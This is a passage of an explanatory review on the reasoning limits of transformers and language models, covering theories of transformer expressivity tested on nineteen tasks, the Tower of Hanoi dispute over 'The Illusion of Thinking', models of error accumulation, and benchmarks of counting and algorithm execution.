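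The number of extra examples grew much faster for shortest paths and for maximum flow, the problem of finding how much can pass through a network with limited capacities. Some of these models had 40 layers, so a lack of layers is an unlikely explanation. Models also failed at parsing with a context-free grammar.

Davidovich and Ringel attribute the parsing failure to a limit on computation. Under an assumption about how very wide networks behave, they proved that transformers cannot capture tasks whose computation grows faster than about the square of the input length. But by their analysis, shortest path and maximum flow are within this limit, so the cause of those failures is still unknown.

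### What a task-specific encoding proves

The addition experiments show that a transformer can learn a rule that works for 100-digit numbers. But the researchers supplied part of the solution. With the units digit first, a model can work out the carry from the previous column. If that column contains 7 and 5 and the answer digit is 3, a carry must have come in, and the total of 13 sends another carry to the next column. Each new digit therefore depends on only five others, the two digits in its own column and the three in the previous one. The place codes identify where those digits are.

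These five digits have only about 20,000 possible combinations, and 20 million training sums contain each one thousands of times on average. A 100-digit sum contains no new combination. Testing on longer numbers therefore measures whether attention still finds the right digits among about 300 tokens, more than whether the model has learned to add.

The researchers supplied comparable help in the other successful experiments: a set number of passes, signposts or a carefully chosen format for the steps. The results are still useful, because no encoding is neutral. Absolute positions make it harder to apply the same rule at a new position, so a failure with them can be as misleading as a success with place codes. It helps to train the same model with several encodings, as Altabaa and colleagues do with nine in the experiments in the next section.

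It is unclear how useful the place codes would be in a general language model. The model's software would have to find every number in a text, split it into single digits and reverse their order. McLeish and colleagues showed that the codes improve addition when combined with RoPE or FIRE, but did not test them on ordinary language.

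## Seven theories of transformers tested on nineteen tasks

The theorems discussed so far rely on different simplified models of a transformer, which often lead to different predictions about which tasks are hard. Altabaa and colleagues collected seven of these models, used each to classify nineteen tasks as easy or hard, and tested the predictions experimentally.

In some tasks, the model computes a property of a whole bit string, such as whether all its bits are 1, or what its majority or parity is. In others, it looks up items by position, combines two or three bits whose positions it has to discover, adds binary numbers, or tracks nested brackets. In graph tasks, it determines whether a particular edge or a path exists. In a *retrieval chain*, the model starts at the last symbol of a list, finds the most recent earlier occurrence of that symbol, and moves to the symbol after it. In the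 list d c b d a b, this hop leads from the final b to the second d, and another hop leads to c.

### What each theory lets attention do

- **Star-free:** Each attention head reads exactly one earlier position, and there are no position codes. A transformer like this can tell in what order symbols occur, but it cannot keep a count.
- **AC0:** Each head still reads one position, but this may come before or after the current one, and the model may use position codes.
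- **TC0:** Attention takes a weighted average over all positions, so the model can count.
- **C-RASP:** Attention averages over earlier positions but gives them all the same weight. The model can count the tokens that meet a condition, but it cannot pick one out by its content.
- **MPC (massively parallel computation):** Positions are like machines that exchange messages of limited size in a fixed number of rounds. Between rounds, each machine can do any amount of calculation.
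- **BAPO (bounded attention prefix oracle):** Wherever one cuts the input in two, the second part receives only a fixed number of summary bits and a fixed number of selected tokens from the first.
- **Sensitivity:** Attention works as it does in a real transformer, but the theory is about training. It rates a task as hard if the average sensitivity grows in proportion to the input length n.

Only Sensitivity concerns learnability. The other six are about expressivity.

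### From a theory to a rating

Altabaa and colleagues applied each theory's own criterion to each task. For example, a task is easy under the TC0 theory if it belongs to the class TC0. They proved many of the missing results themselves, and some ratings depend on unproven conjectures. For seven of the nineteen tasks, all the theories that apply give the same rating, which is easy for five tasks and hard for the two path-finding tasks.

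The ratings mean different things in different theories. AC0 and TC0 are upper limits, so "easy" only means that the theory does not rule the task out. C-RASP gives a stronger guarantee, since every C-RASP program translates into a transformer that performs the same task. BAPO has no proven connection to transformers.

Some ratings also concern a slightly different task from the one in the experiments. For addition, the theories rate checking whether a proposed sum is correct, while the trained models had to write the sum. The difference can be large for Sensitivity, which assumes uniformly random bits. It rates "are all bits 1?" as easy because flipping one bit of a random string almost never changes the answer. In the experiments, half of the strings contained only ones, and flipping any bit of such a string changes the answer. The average sensitivity was therefore at least n/2, so the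 same criterion would have rated the task as hard, although transformers learned it easily.

### The experiments and the scores

In the first experiment, Altabaa and colleagues trained models with four layers and an embedding dimension of 256. They trained and tested each model on one input size between 8 and 256, with 256 to 65,536 training examples. They ran each combination five times, for 2,048 training steps per run. They graded a task as easy if any run at size 256 reached 90% normalized accuracy, a scale on which always giving the best constant answer scores 0.

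The second experiment tested length generalization. The models trained on 8,192 examples of sizes 8 to 32 and were tested on sizes up to 256. Three model sizes and nine position encodings gave 27 architectures, with five runs each. A task was graded "easy" only if a single trained model reached 90% at every size up to 256.

The third experiment used five pretrained language models: GPT-5, GPT-5.4 mini, GPT-4o mini, DeepSeek-V3.2 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. For each task, the models received a description and three solved examples. Their reasoning was switched off because the theories describe a single pass through the layers. A task counted as easy if at least one model reached 90% at size 128.

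The table shows how many ratings matched the grades. The last row is an added baseline that rates every task as hard.

| Theory | Tasks rated hard | Same size (19 tasks) | Longer inputs (16 tasks) | Pretrained models (17 tasks) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C-RASP | 12 | 16 | 13 | 12 |
| Star-free | 11 | 15 | 10 | 11 |
| AC0 | 6 | 12 | 8 | 8 |
| BAPO | 6 | 12 | 8 | 8 |
| TC0 | 2 | 10 | 8 | 4 |
| MPC | 2 | 10 | 8 | 4 |
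| Sensitivity | 1 of 9 | 6 of 9 | 5 of 6 | 2 of 7 |
| Always "hard" | 19 | 11 | 10 | 15 |

Theories that rate more tasks as hard tend to score better, because most of the tasks turned out to be hard. TC0 and MPC do worse than the baseline in all three experiments, and no theory beats the baseline on the pretrained models. Altabaa and colleagues describe Star-free as the most restrictive theory, with eight tasks rated easy, but their table lists only seven for C-RASP.

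In the first experiment, C-RASP identified 10 of the 11 hard tasks and 6 of the 8 easy ones, so its lead on the small models does not come only from predicting that tasks are hard. Its success on longer inputs also agrees with *A Formal Framework for Understanding Length Generalization in Transformers* (2024), which found that whether a C-RASP program exists for a task predicts length generalization much better than older measures of complexity.

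Altabaa and colleagues observe that "hard" ratings were right more often than "easy" ones. In the first experiment, 34 of the 40 hard ratings across all theories were correct, compared with 47 of the 83 easy ones. Part of this difference arose because 58% of the tasks were hard.

### Majority and retrieval

Majority is the best evidence against theories that limit each head to one position. It is hard under star-free, AC0 and BAPO, yet small transformers learned it and generalized from 32 bits to 256. With random bits, a model has to use about 250 of the 256 to reach the 90% threshold, so a rough estimate would not pass.

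C-RASP correctly predicts the results on majority but not on retrieval. Even a single hop is hard according to C-RASP, yet the small models learned one hop at size 256, and 5 of the 27 architectures extended it from size 32 to size 256. However, this test mostly covers short-range retrieval. The lists use four symbols and never repeat a symbol twice in a row, so the previous occurrence of the last symbol is four positions back on average. It is more than 20 positions back in only about one list in 2,200, so a longer list mostly adds symbols that the model can ignore. The proof that C-RASP cannot do one hop also uses lists with immediate repeats, which never occur in the test.

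Altabaa and colleagues make a stronger case with another retrieval task. The input contains L items, each with a different key and a value of +1 or −1, followed by one of the keys, and the model must return that key's value. A single ordinary attention head can do this with a width of about log₂ L. A C-RASP program can carry information from the items to the query only as counts. With s counts, each between 0 and L, the program can distinguish at most (L + 1)^s cases, but there are 2^L possible sets of values, so it needs at least L / log₂(L + 1) counts.

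Altabaa and colleagues also trained models with ordinary attention and with *uniform attention*, which weights all earlier positions equally, as in C-RASP. Ordinary attention scored 100% in every run, up to 64 items. Uniform attention fell to about 55% at 64 items, where guessing gives 50%. The bound cannot explain this failure, because for 64 items it requires only 11 counts. A known program needs 64, and the larger of the two uniform models, with a width of 256 and four layers, should have enough room for it. As they acknowledge, the models may have failed because this program is hard to learn.

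The small models also failed at longer retrieval chains, learning two hops only for lists of eight symbols and never learning three. Depth was probably not the obstacle, because the models had four layers and *Transformers, parallel computation, and logarithmic depth* (2024) gives a construction for k hops that needs only ⌊log₂ k⌋ + 2, which is three layers for either two or three hops. C-RASP is credited with predicting these failures, but its proof for k hops requires at least k + 3 different symbols, so it does not cover two or three hops with four symbols.

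Other research suggests that the order of training matters. *Language models can learn implicit multi-hop reasoning* (2025) found that language models can learn two to four hops without written steps, but the training data they need grows exponentially with the number of hops. Starting with easier problems reduced this amount considerably, while mixing easy and hard problems helped only a little. *Learning Compositional Functions with Transformers from Easy-to-Hard Data* (2025) proves that, for a related task, the number of examples needs to grow only polynomially with the number of hops under an easy-to-hard curriculum, while a broad class of learning methods faces exponential growth without one. *Loop, Think, & Generalize* (2026) adds problems with one more hop only when a model reaches 95% accuracy on the current ones. Altabaa and colleagues trained a new model for each number of hops,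 without a curriculum.

### Addition and brackets

Binary addition is in AC0, because a circuit can work out all the carries in parallel. It should therefore be easy according to AC0, TC0, MPC and Sensitivity, but the small models succeeded only on short numbers. Their accuracy on longer numbers rose with more training data and varied widely between runs, which suggests a training problem. The models were trained on at most 65,536 different sums, while McLeish and colleagues used 20 million to train models that learned to add 100-digit numbers using place codes.

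The marking is also strict, since all 257 bits of the sum of two 256-bit numbers must be right. A model that got 99.9% of the bits right, with independent errors, would solve only 77% of the sums. In the version used for the grades, the highest bit comes first, so the model has to work out the carries before it writes anything.

In the bracket task with one type of bracket and no limit on depth, the results of the first two experiments seem to contradict each other. Models trained and tested on strings of the same size succeeded only up to 64 pairs of brackets, but one model trained on strings of at most 32 pairs succeeded up to 256.

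Position encoding probably explains the difference. The first experiment used only rotary encoding, while the successful model had no position codes, just a token marking the start of the string. Without position codes, a natural solution is to count opening and closing brackets, as the task's C-RASP program does. The second experiment also had more chances to find a solution because it tried 135 models (27 architectures with five runs each), of which only this one succeeded.

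With a depth limit of four, the pattern reversed. The models learned strings of every size they trained on, with one or two types of bracket, but none generalized to strings of 256 pairs.

### Parity on eight bits

Four theories (Star-free, AC0, C-RASP and Sensitivity) correctly rate parity as hard. The first three do so because their simplified transformers cannot express parity at every length. But the small models failed at just eight bits, where only 256 strings exist. The largest training set had 65,536 examples, so each string appeared about 256 times, and the model went through the set eight times. Even so, training accuracy was between 49.7% and 59.1% in the five runs.

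The model had about three million weights, more than enough to store all 256 answers, so a lack of capacity is a very unlikely explanation. Kozachinskiy and colleagues suggest that training may fail on tasks like this because the model overfits or because the error surface is too rugged for training to find a solution. The second explanation fits the result better, since a model that overfits does well on its training examples.

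Altabaa and colleagues think Sensitivity comes closest to the real cause, but its theorem is about the limit of very long inputs, so it does not explain a failure at eight bits. Hahn and Rofin, who developed the theory, trained transformers on parity at lengths from 4 to 30. After discarding runs that did not converge, they had 39 successful runs at length 25. In those runs, the error dropped suddenly. Altabaa and colleagues trained their models for only 2,048 steps, so they may have stopped before such a drop. The two studies also used different position encodings, training losses and attention patterns, so the number of steps may not be the only reason for the different results.

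Parity is also hard for some other neural networks. The usual proofs show that any given training method fails on the parity of some subset of the bits, but not that it fails on the parity of the whole string. *Hardness of Learning Fixed Parities with Neural Networks* (Shoshani and Shamir, 2025) closed this gap for networks with one hidden layer by proving that a noisy form of gradient descent learns nothing useful about any fixed parity over enough bits. But recurrent networks learn parity easily and extend it to longer strings, according to Hahn and Rofin. These networks read one bit at a time, so they only have to update a running parity.

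### How the grades depend on training

As with parity, the "hard" grade for deciding whether a graph contains a particular edge may reflect the training rather than the architecture. The small models failed when they received feedback only on the final answer. Altabaa and colleagues then labelled every edge in the training data according to whether it matched the query, and put the query before the list of edges. With these changes, the same architecture solved the task at size 256.

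The "easy" grades can be just as fragile. One of the hidden-position tasks asks for the parity of a few fixed bits. At most one of the 25 runs succeeded at each size from 64 upwards, but one was enough for an "easy" grade.

For at least seven of the eleven tasks graded as hard in the first experiment, there is a known construction or evidence that better training would help:

| Task graded hard | Reason to think a small transformer can solve it |
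|---|---|
| Parity | A four-layer construction exists, and other researchers have trained models on up to 30 bits |
| Whether all or any of the looked-up bits are 1 | Models solved sizes up to between 16 and 64, and more data seemed to help |
| Binary addition | More data helped, and other models have learned long sums |
| Unlimited nesting, one type of bracket | A model without position codes succeeded |
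| Two hops; three hops | A three-layer construction exists |
| Whether an edge exists | Models succeeded with feedback on every edge |

If better training solved these seven tasks at size 256, the ranking would reverse, with TC0 and MPC matching 17 of the 19 grades and C-RASP only 11. The scores therefore measure how well each theory predicts the results of this training procedure, and are much weaker evidence about which theory best describes what transformers can express.

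### Small trained models and large pretrained ones

With reasoning switched off, the large pretrained models succeeded on only two of the seventeen tasks at size 128: telling whether all bits in a string were 1, and whether a graph contained a particular edge. The small models had failed the edge task under ordinary training, but they had learned several tasks that the pretrained models failed, namely majority, looking up an item by position, a single retrieval hop and nesting of limited depth.

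The small and large models had somewhat different tasks. A small model trained on up to 65,536 examples, while a large one got a description and three examples of size 12. Wording and input format may matter too. In the look-up task, a small model can learn to match each position's own token to a place in the list, while a large model has to read an ordinary number and find, say, the 87th letter in a row of 128. In the edge task, a large model can search for two node names that appear together, which is probably much closer to what it learned to do from ordinary text.

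Altabaa and colleagues also tested GPT-5 with medium reasoning on the same prompts. It now solved most of the tasks up to size 128, including parity, chains of three hops and the two path-finding tasks that are hard under every applicable theory. This does not contradict the theories, because a model that writes out steps uses more than a single pass.

The remaining failures were on brackets, binary addition and checking whether three looked-up bits were all 1. Altabaa and colleagues attribute the bracket failures to the answer format, which requires a list of legal next tokens for every point in the string. On binary addition, GPT-5 ran out of tokens in 3% to 25% of its responses, depending on the format, and these counted as wrong. Excluding them would have raised accuracy by up to 58 percentage points at some intermediate sizes but would not have changed any grades.

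## The dispute over Tower of Hanoi and reasoning models

Long written solutions can also fail, and in June 2025 a study from Apple set off a public dispute about why. *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh et al., 2025) tested *reasoning models*, which are language models trained, mainly through reinforcement learning, to write a long chain of thought before they answer. On all four puzzles in the study, accuracy fell to almost zero once the puzzle exceeded a certain size.

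### Four puzzles of adjustable size

- **Tower of Hanoi:** N disks of different sizes sit on the first of three pegs, with the largest at the bottom. The solver moves the stack to the third peg, one disk at a time, and never puts a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution has 2^N − 1 moves.
- **Checker Jumping:** N red and N blue checkers stand in a row with one empty space between the colours, and the two colours must swap sides. A checker can slide forward into the empty space or jump over one checker of the other colour, but never move back. This takes (N + 1)² − 1 moves.
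- **River Crossing:** N actors and their N agents cross a river in a small boat. No actor may be with someone else's agent unless their own agent is there too. The boat holds two people for up to three pairs, and three people for more.
- **Blocks World:** The solver rearranges N blocks from two stacks into one stack in a given order, moving only the top block of a stack. The number of moves grows roughly in proportion to N.

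Shojaee and colleagues compared Claude 3.7 Sonnet with and without thinking, and DeepSeek-R1 with its non-reasoning counterpart, DeepSeek-V3. They also tested o3-mini and a smaller version of R1. They collected 25 answers from each model at each puzzle size, allowed up to 64,000 tokens per answer, and checked every move with a simulator. A single illegal move made an answer wrong, but the solution did not have to be the shortest.

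"The Illusion of Thinking" describes three ranges of difficulty. On small puzzles, ordinary models matched or beat reasoning models and used fewer tokens. On medium-sized puzzles, the reasoning models did better. On large ones, both kinds scored zero. In Tower of Hanoi, accuracy began to collapse at 7 or 8 disks. Most models already failed at River Crossing with 3 pairs, which takes 11 moves, and at Checker Jumping with 4 checkers of each colour, which takes 24.

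The models' reasoning at first grew longer as the puzzles got larger. Close to the point of collapse it began to shrink, although the models were mostly well below their token limit. The effect was strongest in o3-mini and weaker in Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Shojaee and colleagues take this decline as a sign of a basic limit on how far this kind of reasoning can scale.

Gary Marcus, a prominent critic of language models, went further in *A Knockout Blow for LLMs*, published in Communications of the ACM, arguing that models that cannot solve a puzzle Herbert Simon solved with AI in 1957 are very unlikely to lead to human-level general intelligence. He acknowledged that many people also fail at 8 disks, but replied that people invented computers for exactly such tedious problems. His reply makes ordinary software the standard of comparison, so it matters whether a model is allowed to write a program.

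### How small errors add up

As with the sums of 256-bit numbers, small error rates add up over a long list of moves. If a model gets each move right with probability p, independently of the others, it solves N disks with probability p^(2^N − 1). The third column of this table shows the result for 99.9% accuracy per move:

| Disks | Moves | Constant error rate | Error that builds up |
|---|---|---|---|
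| 5 | 31 | 97% | 100% |
| 7 | 127 | 88% | 99.8% |
| 8 | 255 | 77% | 77% |
| 10 | 1,023 | 36% | 9% |
| 12 | 4,095 | 2% | under 1% |

Each extra disk roughly doubles the number of moves and so roughly squares the probability of success. A model that succeeds 90% of the time would drop to about 81% with one more disk, then to 66%, 43%, 19% and 3%. A graph of success rate against number of disks would appear to show a collapse, although the model itself has not changed.

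Shojaee and colleagues reply that they ran DeepSeek-R1 at *temperature zero*, where a model always writes its most likely next token instead of sampling one at random from the probabilities it predicts. R1 then collapsed at 8 disks. With sampling, it still solved 18.2% of the 8-disk puzzles and collapsed at 9. Random sampling is therefore not the main cause of the collapse, but the test does not rule out small errors of other kinds, because a model's most likely token can also be wrong. In Blocks World, R1 collapsed at 4 blocks without sampling and at 30 with it, which seems inconsistent with the claim that sampling makes no difference to the collapse.

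Their better reply is that a low error rate per move doesn't explain failures on short puzzles. A model that gets each move right 99.9% of the time would solve an 11-move puzzle 98.9% of the time and a 24-move puzzle 97.6% of the time. The failures on River Crossing and Checker Jumping must come from another cause or from a far higher error rate per move.

The position of the first error is also evidence against a constant error rate of one in a thousand, which would put the first error around move 1,000 on average. The models typically made their first error around move 100 with 10 disks and around move 40 or 50 with 8. An error rate of 1% would fit these positions better, since half of all attempts would then fail within the first 69 moves. But a constant rate should produce the first error at about the same move regardless of the number of disks, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet sometimes failed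 before move 50 with 12 disks even though it got past move 100 with 10.

*BeyondBench* (2025) gives an example from a much smaller model, Qwen3-4B, on the 7-disk puzzle. The paper lists the model's first 22 moves as correct. Move 23 was an illegal move of disk 5. In the shortest solution, every odd-numbered move is of the smallest disk. The model then generated 40 more lines, and its output ended with a statement that the puzzle was solved at move 63. Solving the puzzle takes at least 127 moves with seven disks and 63 with six.

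Raju and Netrapalli (2026), in *A Model of Errors in Transformers*, also found that a constant error rate fits poorly. They propose that attention gives slightly too much weight to irrelevant tokens. When a text repeats the same few tokens many times, these small errors point in the same direction and add up instead of cancelling out. The model writes a wrong token once the total passes a threshold. Their formula has two parameters: a noise rate r, and q, roughly the number of directions in which the model can plausibly go wrong. For q = 2 it becomes

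accuracy = 1 − e^(−1/(r·c²)),

where c is the length of the task. The last column of the table above uses this version, with r chosen to match the constant rate at 255 moves. Accuracy stays almost perfect for longer and then falls faster, which is closer to the pattern that Shojaee and colleagues reported.

To test this on Tower of Hanoi, Raju and Netrapalli asked models for the first c moves of a 10-disk puzzle. They labelled the disks in random order so that a memorized solution would not help. They also gave the models a simple rule for finding which disk to move, based on the position of the last 1 in the binary move number, counting from the right. Move 12 is 1100 in binary, so the third-smallest disk moves. Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1 still lost accuracy as c grew, in line with the formula.

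The formula also fitted most of the other seven tasks, over about 200,000 prompts in total. It did not fit Gemini 2.5 Pro's results on ordinary addition, but it did when the prompt prescribed a method, so the model may have been using different methods at different lengths. These results are good evidence that errors accumulate over long answers, but weaker evidence that attention is the source of the errors, because a version of the formula that assumes uncorrelated errors fitted about as well.

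### Output limits and impossible puzzles

In *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, a comment drafted mostly by the language model Claude Opus, Lawsen (2025) blames the design of the experiments. At about 10 tokens per move, a 12-disk solution takes some 41,000 tokens and a 13-disk solution 82,000, which exceeds the limit of 64,000. Lawsen also cites a replication in which a model stopped listing moves and wrote that it was doing so to keep the answer from getting too long. A simulator marks such an answer wrong, just as it does one that contains an illegal move.

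Shojaee and colleagues have since removed puzzles with more than 12 disks. They point out that the solution for 8 disks is far below the token limit, as Lawsen's estimate of about 2,600 tokens confirms, and that the first error usually comes early in the list of moves. A model that makes an illegal move at position 40 has not just shortened its answer. Lawsen concedes that the collapse comes well before the token limit, and suggests that models stop because they misjudge how much they can write. That could explain why the reasoning gets shorter, since a model that recognizes the pattern may go straight to the final list, but it does not explain the illegal moves.

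Lawsen's objection to River Crossing is more serious. The puzzle has no solution for six or more pairs when the boat holds three people, but the original study included such cases and marked the models wrong on them. In the revised version, Shojaee and colleagues limit the puzzle to fewer than six pairs. They say that larger puzzles need a boat for four, which changes the nature of the problem, and that their conclusion stands because most models already failed with three pairs.

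Lawsen also objects that the Blocks World prompt asked for the shortest solution, although the simulator accepted any valid one. Finding the shortest solution is NP-hard, so no known method does it quickly for all large cases, while finding a nearly shortest one takes time proportional to the number of blocks. The revised study's prompt asks only for a sequence of moves.

### The July 2025 replication

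Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, repeated both disputed puzzles with Gemini 2.5 Pro, ten times per setting. To remove the output limit in Tower of Hanoi, they asked for only a few moves at a time and started each request from the position the last one had reached. The model still failed consistently from about 8 disks, so the output limit is not the whole explanation. Small errors could still explain the failures, because splitting up the list does not reduce the number of moves that have to be right.

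In a second version, two copies of the model took turns and shared a record of the moves. This version did worse, with failures starting at 4 disks. The copies mostly made legal moves but went back and forth without getting closer to the goal.

River Crossing gave the opposite result. When Dellibarda Varela and colleagues used only solvable puzzles, Gemini 2.5 Pro reliably solved cases with up to 100 pairs. It also had little trouble with a two-person boat, the setting in which most of the models Apple tested had failed with three pairs. Failure at 11 moves was therefore a weakness of particular models, not of reasoning models in general, which greatly weakens Shojaee and colleagues' best reply.

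The 100-pair puzzle is easier than its size suggests. With a boat for four, two pairs can cross together and one pair can bring the boat back, repeating this until everyone is across after 197 crossings. Each actor stays with their own agent throughout. The model did worst with 5 pairs and a boat for three. That puzzle can be solved in eleven crossings, but no such simple routine exists for it, so the solver has to plan ahead.

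### Knowing the method and carrying it out

Lawsen asked several models, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet and o3, for a program that prints the solution for 15 disks. Nearly all the answers were correct and used under 5,000 tokens, although the full solution has 32,767 moves. Lawsen ran too few trials to give a precise success rate, but there is little reason to doubt the result. Raju and Netrapalli also assume that language models can easily write code for such tasks.

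Shojaee and colleagues reply that standard programs for these puzzles are probably in the training data, so writing one reveals little about reasoning. They compare a model that does this to a student who uses software in an exam on integration by hand. They want to measure whether a model can carry out a long series of logical steps by itself.

"The Illusion of Thinking" reports an experiment in which the prompt included the standard recursive algorithm for Tower of Hanoi. Accuracy still collapsed at about the same puzzle size, so the models probably did not fail because they didn't know the method. The evidence from both sides therefore suggests that the models could state a correct procedure but could not carry it out reliably for hundreds of moves.

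The matching test on Checker Jumping is less informative. The algorithm in that prompt tries possible moves and backtracks when it gets stuck, so a model that follows it still has to search for the solution. A model's failure therefore does not show that it cannot execute prescribed steps.

Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025) show in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* how much success depends on how the work is divided. Their system solved the 20-disk puzzle, which takes 1,048,575 moves, without a mistake. It used GPT-4.1-mini, a small model not specially trained to reason. Each call gave the model the strategy, the current position and the previous move, and the model had to return only the next move and the new position.

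The system asked for each move several times, until one answer was three votes ahead of every other. It discarded answers that were badly formatted or longer than 750 tokens, because these were wrong more often. If a single answer is right with probability p and all wrong answers agree with one another, which is the worst case, then a lead of k votes picks the right move with probability

1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)^k).

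Without voting, a model with 99.9% accuracy per move would practically never complete a million moves without an error. Requiring each chosen move to lead by two votes would raise the chance of a perfect solution to about 35%, and requiring a lead of three would raise it to 99.9%. These figures assume that errors are independent. The errors mostly were, but one move took 18 rounds of voting.

This result shows that the individual moves are easy even for a small model, so the hard part is keeping hundreds of them consistent within one long text. It does not show that a language model can solve 20 disks in one answer, because people supplied the strategy and the division into steps, and ordinary software passed the position from one call to the next.

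### Whether newer models still collapse

*Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models* (Utsho, Ameen and colleagues, 2026) tested six models without tools on nine puzzles, three of which were also in Apple's study. The models included GPT-5 Pro, Gemini 3 Pro Preview and DeepSeek V3.2. GPT-5 Pro solved about 80% of all problems and Gemini 3 Pro more than 70%. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Apple had also tested, was among the weakest.

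| Puzzle | Results by difficulty level |
|---|---|
| Tower of Hanoi | All models solved levels 1 and 2. Only Gemini 3 Pro and DeepSeek V3.2 avoided collapse at level 4. |
| Checker Jumping | Several models collapsed from level 2. GPT-5 Pro lasted longest, but all collapsed by levels 5 and 6. |
| River Crossing | Most models often collapsed from level 2 on. GPT-5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro remained stable. |

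Without code, then, the models still collapse, but at a different point. How far that point has moved is unclear, because the levels do not translate into numbers of disks or checkers. "Collapse" is also used more narrowly here, to mean that the model produced no complete, readable solution within its token budget. In Checker Jumping, the grading program accepts moves in which a checker jumps over another of its own colour, so the puzzle is easier than Apple's. Developers have released stronger models since this test, so the current limit is probably higher.

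In 2025, models could already solve Tower of Hanoi by writing code. The same few lines work for 8 disks or 80, so the program gets no harder to write as the number of disks grows. A program that tries every possibility can also easily solve small cases of the other puzzles.

Utsho and colleagues interpret their results on the assumption that models reasoning algorithmically get worse gradually, while models relying on pattern matching collapse abruptly. But the arithmetic above shows that a model that follows the correct algorithm with a small error rate also collapses abruptly if each level doubles the number of moves. Their own description of Tower of Hanoi includes the formula for this doubling.

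### What "size" measures

Shojaee and colleagues measure difficulty across puzzles by the number of moves in the solution, which they call *compositional depth*. Lawsen objects that this mixes up the labour of writing a solution with the difficulty of finding it. The results for individual puzzles support the objection:

| Puzzle | Moves | Possible positions | Result without code |
|---|---|---|---|
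| Hanoi, 8 disks | 255 | 6,561 | Apple's models and Gemini 2.5 Pro mostly fail |
| Checker Jumping, 4 of each colour | 24 | 630 | Apple's models mostly fail |
| River Crossing, 3 pairs, boat for 2 | 11 | at most 128 | Apple's models mostly fail, Gemini 2.5 Pro succeeds |
| River Crossing, 5 pairs, boat for 3 | 11 | at most 2,048 | the hardest River Crossing case for Gemini 2.5 Pro |
| River Crossing, 100 pairs, boat for 4 | 197 | at most 3 × 10^60 | Gemini 2.5 Pro succeeds |

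Whether models can solve a puzzle depends more on how far ahead the solver has to look before choosing a move than on the number of moves or positions, neither of which predicts success. In Tower of Hanoi and the 100-pair crossing, a fixed rule gives the next move, but in Checker Jumping a legal move can lead to a dead end many moves later because checkers cannot move backward.

Even this *search difficulty* depends on what the solver knows. Lawsen gives Tower of Hanoi a branching factor of 1, meaning one option at each step. The rules usually allow three moves, so the factor is 1 only for a solver who already knows the rule for choosing among them. Shojaee and colleagues similarly suggest that models do badly on River Crossing because larger examples are rare on the web. They therefore advise against comparing difficulty between puzzles and use size mainly to track a model's performance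 within one puzzle.

The third scale is the amount of computation per step, which depends on the procedure as well as the puzzle. With the recursive algorithm for Tower of Hanoi, the model has to remember which subtasks are unfinished, and there can be as many of these as there are disks. With the binary rule, it only has to count the moves and track the disks' positions.

Adding a disk changes several of these quantities at once, so a fall in accuracy doesn't show which one is responsible. Two of the experiments separate the number of disks from the length of the answer. Raju and Netrapalli kept the puzzle at 10 disks and varied only the number of moves they asked for, and accuracy fell as that number rose. Meyerson and colleagues asked for one move at a time and varied the number of disks, and the error rate hardly changed. The two experiments used different models and prompts, but together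 they suggest that the length of the answer causes most of the difficulty in Tower of Hanoi, and that the number of disks matters mainly because more disks require a longer answer.

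## Whether results on these tasks carry over to other reasoning

Few people need a language model to solve Tower of Hanoi or work out the parity of a bit string, but researchers use such tasks because they hope the results also apply to mathematics, programming and everyday questions. For the results to apply that widely, a model should at least carry out the same procedure equally well whatever it is applied to.

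### Counting cities and counting chemicals

A counting program works the same way for cities as for chemicals. *Semantic Content Determines Algorithmic Performance* (Ríos-García, Alampara and Jablonka, 2026) tested whether language models do too by asking four models to count the items in lists of addresses, chemical names, cities, people's names, phone numbers or emojis. Vertical bars separated the items, no item appeared twice, and the models had to count every item. The lists had about ten to 600 items, and each model saw 80 lists of each kind.

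The table shows the gap in percentage points between the kind of item a model counted best and the kind it counted worst:

| Model | Plain list | Question names the separator | Tags around each item |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 41.2 | 40.0 | 41.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 23.7 | 23.7 | 25.0 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 13.7 | 8.7 | 2.5 |
| Kimi K2 | 6.3 | 12.5 | 7.5 |

The abstract reports variation of over 40% in frontier models, but only o3 had a gap that large. If a model were right half the time on every kind of item, chance alone would still produce a gap of about 14 points between the highest and lowest of six samples of 80 lists. Chance could therefore explain the results for DeepSeek and Kimi, but not o3's.

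It is less clear that the meaning of the items causes the gap. To control for item length, Ríos-García and colleagues also built lists with equal numbers of tokens, and every gap was still above 25 points. But a city takes about 3 tokens and a chemical name about 41, so a 1,000-token list holds more than 200 cities but only about 24 chemicals, and one would expect a wide gap anyway. Better evidence against length as the cause is that models had trouble with emojis, which are short, and coped well with phone numbers, which are longer.

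Another control suggests that the items' meaning does not explain the differences in accuracy. The researchers shuffled the tokens inside each item, which turns a city's name into gibberish. This changed results considerably at first, but when the question named the separator, models did about as well on shuffled lists as on ordinary ones. In the appendix, the researchers conclude that models respond to the distribution of tokens rather than to their meaning, which fits poorly with the paper's title. Whether the cause is meaning or token distribution, o3's accuracy depended on something that a counting procedure should ignore.

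More than half of the models' wrong answers were multiples of ten, so the models were probably often estimating. Giving three of the models a Python tool raised accuracy but widened the gap. The prompt didn't require them to use the tool, so a model could still submit a number that no program had computed.

Ríos-García and colleagues also argue, with less evidence, that unrelated training changes these weaknesses unpredictably. A 13-billion-parameter model improved from 20% to 30% on phone numbers after further training with one method, but only to 23% with another method on the same dataset.

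### Scores by type of algorithm

A model that counts badly may still sort well, so a broad test needs many procedures. For *AlgBench*, Sun, Yu and colleagues (2026) had experienced competitive programmers write more than 3,000 new problems covering 27 algorithms. Each problem is meant to need exactly one algorithm, which the prompt names. The models could write up to 32,000 tokens of reasoning but could not run code.

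| Type of algorithm | DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale | Gemini 3 Pro | Grok 4 | o3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct procedures, such as recursion | 92% | 89% | 77% | 90% |
| Arrays and sorted lists, such as binary search | 88% | 83% | 80% | 75% |
| Graph structure, such as matching | 70% | 70% | 78% | 69% |
| Best choice at each step, such as greedy methods | 69% | 63% | 71% | 68% |
| Dynamic programming and similar methods | 49% | 43% | 48% | 45% |
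| Search guided by an estimate of the remaining distance | 49% | 30% | 39% | 39% |

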